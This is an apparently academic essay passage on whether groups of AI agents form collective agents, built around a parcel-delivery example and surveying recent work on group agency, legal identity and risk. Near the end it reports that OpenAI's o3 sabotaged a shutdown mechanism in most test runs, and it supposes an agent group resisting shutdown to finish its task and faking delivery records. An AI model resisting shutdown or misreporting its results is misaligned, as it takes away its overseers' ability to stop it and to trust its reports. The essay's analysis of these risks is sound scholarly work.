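The definition also has to specify a time period. The workers may exchange nothing within one second, and the company may replace the model, the store and the task within a year. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) compare such an agent to the Ship of Theseus, whose crew gradually replace every plank. They point out that psychological continuity does not settle how much change an agent can survive.

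One instance can also serve several groups. An agent that checks maps might answer questions from the parcel group and from an ambulance service's group on the same evening. Hejl's answer for people also works here. The agent belongs to each group only to the extent that it takes part, so an investigator should assign its individual actions, rather than the whole agent, to groups. But the agent may keep everything it has read that evening in one working text. If it tells the parcel group to avoid a street that ambulances will need, the ambulance group's plans have affected the parcel group's. One such tip would not merge the groups, but regular exchanges in both directions might.

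### How current work defines such groups

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) draw on List and Pettit to suggest that many AI systems with roughly human abilities could form "Group Agents", such as fully automated corporations. A group's beliefs and aims might differ from those of its members. People might design these groups, or the groups might emerge from markets in AI services. In the extreme case, all the members would be copies of one agent. Members could exchange information so quickly that a chief executive could in effect talk to every employee, which would reduce the need for layers of management.

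They expect such groups to solve problems that no member could solve, but this ability is separate from agency. A committee can have a view of its own and still decide worse than its best member. They also leave open whether a group of similar models benefits from being a group. Human groups benefit from specialisation, whereas in today's AI groups, they say, specialisation is often superficial and the gains often come from doing many things at once.

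Fourie classifies agency along three dimensions: moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human. Of the eight resulting types, three are conventional, three contested and two controversial. A company is a collective, legal, non-human agent, which is a conventional type. Treating a single AI system as a legal agent is controversial. Companies have legal standing because the law confers it. Nobody has conferred it on the parcel group, so being collective and non-human does not give the group a better claim to legal agency than any of its workers has. The typology classifies agents that somebody has already identified, and it does not provide a test for when twenty-one AI systems form a single agent.

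Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, propose a measure of performance:

Γ = Φ_M / Φ_S

Φ_M is how well the group performs, and Φ_S is the best that a single agent can do with the same total budget. Suppose the parcel group's plans get 94 per cent of parcels delivered on time, while a single agent manages 70 per cent with one worker's budget and 92 per cent with the whole group's budget. Then Γ = 94/92, or about 1.02, so most of the group's apparent one-third advantage over the agent with the smaller budget came from its larger budget.

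Fan and colleagues interpret a Γ above 1 as a sign that the whole is greater than the sum of its parts. That phrase has a different meaning for Riedl's score, which concerns prediction. A group can have a Γ below 1 and still be a single agent, because coordination takes effort that one planner would save. The company can therefore use Γ to judge whether the group is worth running, but not whether it is a single agent.

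### Which definition suits which purpose

The one-agent causal model is the best starting point for predicting conduct, because it specifies a goal and an investigator can test it by changing the circumstances. It needs one more condition, to exclude agents that merely behave alike. A set of AI agents is a collective agent over a stated period if a model that treats them as one agent with a stated goal predicts how their joint conduct changes with circumstances, and if the model's success depends on their interactions. The parcel group meets this definition.

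With this addition, the definition excludes two copies that share a van only because each reasons that the other will choose alike, even though they act like a collective agent. Someone who wants to predict their behavior should still model them as one agent.

Responsibility raises different questions. If the night's plan sends a van the wrong way down a street and it hits a cyclist, she needs to find the company, and it hardly matters to her whether the group is an agent. Arbel and colleagues use "thin" identity to mean tying each AI action to a human or company that can answer for it. They think the law will also need "thick" identity, which sorts AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, because owners cannot foresee or supervise everything their agents do.

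They illustrate thick identity with identical twins. If neither twin cares about the other, the law has to punish the one who did wrong. If both are content as long as either gets what she wants, punishing one deters neither, and the law has to treat them as a single agent. The parcel workers may resemble the twins in the second case. If each cares only that the parcels arrive, shutting down one worker for breaking a rule would not deter the others.

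Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a new kind of company that humans would own and AI agents would run. It would hold money and computing power, and could act only through a secure digital certificate. The AI managers would have reason to share control only with agents that had the same goals, and badly organised A-corps would run out of money. This might make groups easier to identify, but it would also change them. An A-corp would vet its own members and have to earn enough to keep running, which would bring it closer to autonomy in Varela's sense than the parcel group is.

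Being an agent is also not enough for responsibility. Grinbaum argues that complexity alone does not make a system responsible, because responsibility belongs to human practices of judging and resolving conflicts. In his view, the group that formed on the message board in July had authority over its members, but no institution existed to hold it responsible. Fourie holds that any legal agency for AI systems should add to the responsibility of developers and owners, not replace it.

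The number of individuals in a system depends on what one counts. At any moment on a given night, the parcel company's system contains one model, twenty-one instances and one group. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) reports six ways of framing an AI self: as the weights, an instance, a collective, a lineage, a character, or a model together with its tools and setting. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) considers counting individuals by the hardware they run on, but the same hardware can run several models. Measuring total computation avoids this problem but does not give a number of individuals.

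Counting groups by organisational closure is the least arbitrary method, because the groups' own processes determine where one ends and the next begins. Few current groups have organisational closure, so for the rest, any count has to specify the period it covers and its purpose.

### From "not autopoietic" to "no separate risk"

Someone who accepts Varela's case against social autopoiesis might go on to argue:

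1. A group of AI agents is not autopoietic.
2. Therefore it is not an agent.
3. Therefore it poses no risk beyond those its members pose individually.

The first statement is true of present groups, but the second follows only if every agent is autopoietic. List and Pettit's conditions do not require autopoiesis, and even enactive philosophers can reject that requirement. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) require an agent to sustain itself as an individual, but they allow that a network of habits can do this, not only a metabolism. They deny that language models are autonomous agents, partly because a model is not the product of its own activity.

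The third statement does not follow from the second either, because a group can do harm without being an agent in any sense. Suppose each worker may send up to three vans an hour down a main street that can take forty an hour. Twenty workers can send sixty and block the street, even though each keeps to its limit and no agent aims to cause a jam. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) finds that the bias of a group of language-model agents depends on the group's size, and sometimes changes abruptly with it. Testing one agent or a small group may therefore not reveal what a large group will do.

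People can also lose control without any AI gaining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. If the parcel company dismisses its human planners and then cannot deliver when the agents fail, it has lost control of its deliveries.

Weak unity may be a source of risk. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) accepts that AI systems are artefacts, which are less unified than living things and have ends that people impose on them. It concludes that AI systems can be expected to pursue unintended instrumental goals, which are goals useful as means to other ends. This is because an artefact's many parts have their own causal powers, and nothing in its nature limits it to what its makers intended.

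Barandiaran and Almendros would not endorse the inference. They warn that people who dismiss language models as mere statistical processors overlook what the models can do, and therefore some of the risks.

A group that does nothing to keep itself going should be easier to stop, but a group can resist being stopped without valuing its own existence. If its task is to deliver a plan by midnight, a shutdown at eleven prevents it from finishing. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research, an AI safety group, in which OpenAI's 2025 model o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Models that already resisted did so more when the prompt said the computer held their only copy. So in a group of copies, stopping one agent may matter little to the others if they can finish its work.

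Enactive philosophers can accept all this and still deny that the group has aims of its own. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) holds that language models have no standards of success of their own, because such standards arise from a system's need to maintain itself. The parcel group has nothing at stake, unlike the agents that Masumori and colleagues built, which had to secure the resources they needed to run. If the company told the group to make every delivery as slow as possible, it could pursue that goal just as well and lose nothing.

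Some of the evidence for this view is out of date. Barandiaran and Almendros wrote that a model never realises it has made a mistake unless somebody prompts it, but current models often detect errors and backtrack while they work. The argument still holds, because a system can check its work against a standard somebody else has set.

The enactive reply gives good reason to doubt that anything is good or bad for the parcel group, which matters to whether the company could wrong it. But a van on a route the group chose can injure a cyclist just as badly if the group's aim is borrowed. The reply also doesn't show that the group's aims are the company's. Arbel and colleagues point out that an agent's goals come from its training data, rewards, prompts and surroundings, which often conflict and which nobody fully controls. The parcel group might reduce the number of late deliveries on record by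 marking parcels as delivered before they arrive. The company never wanted that, and it does nothing to keep the group in existence.
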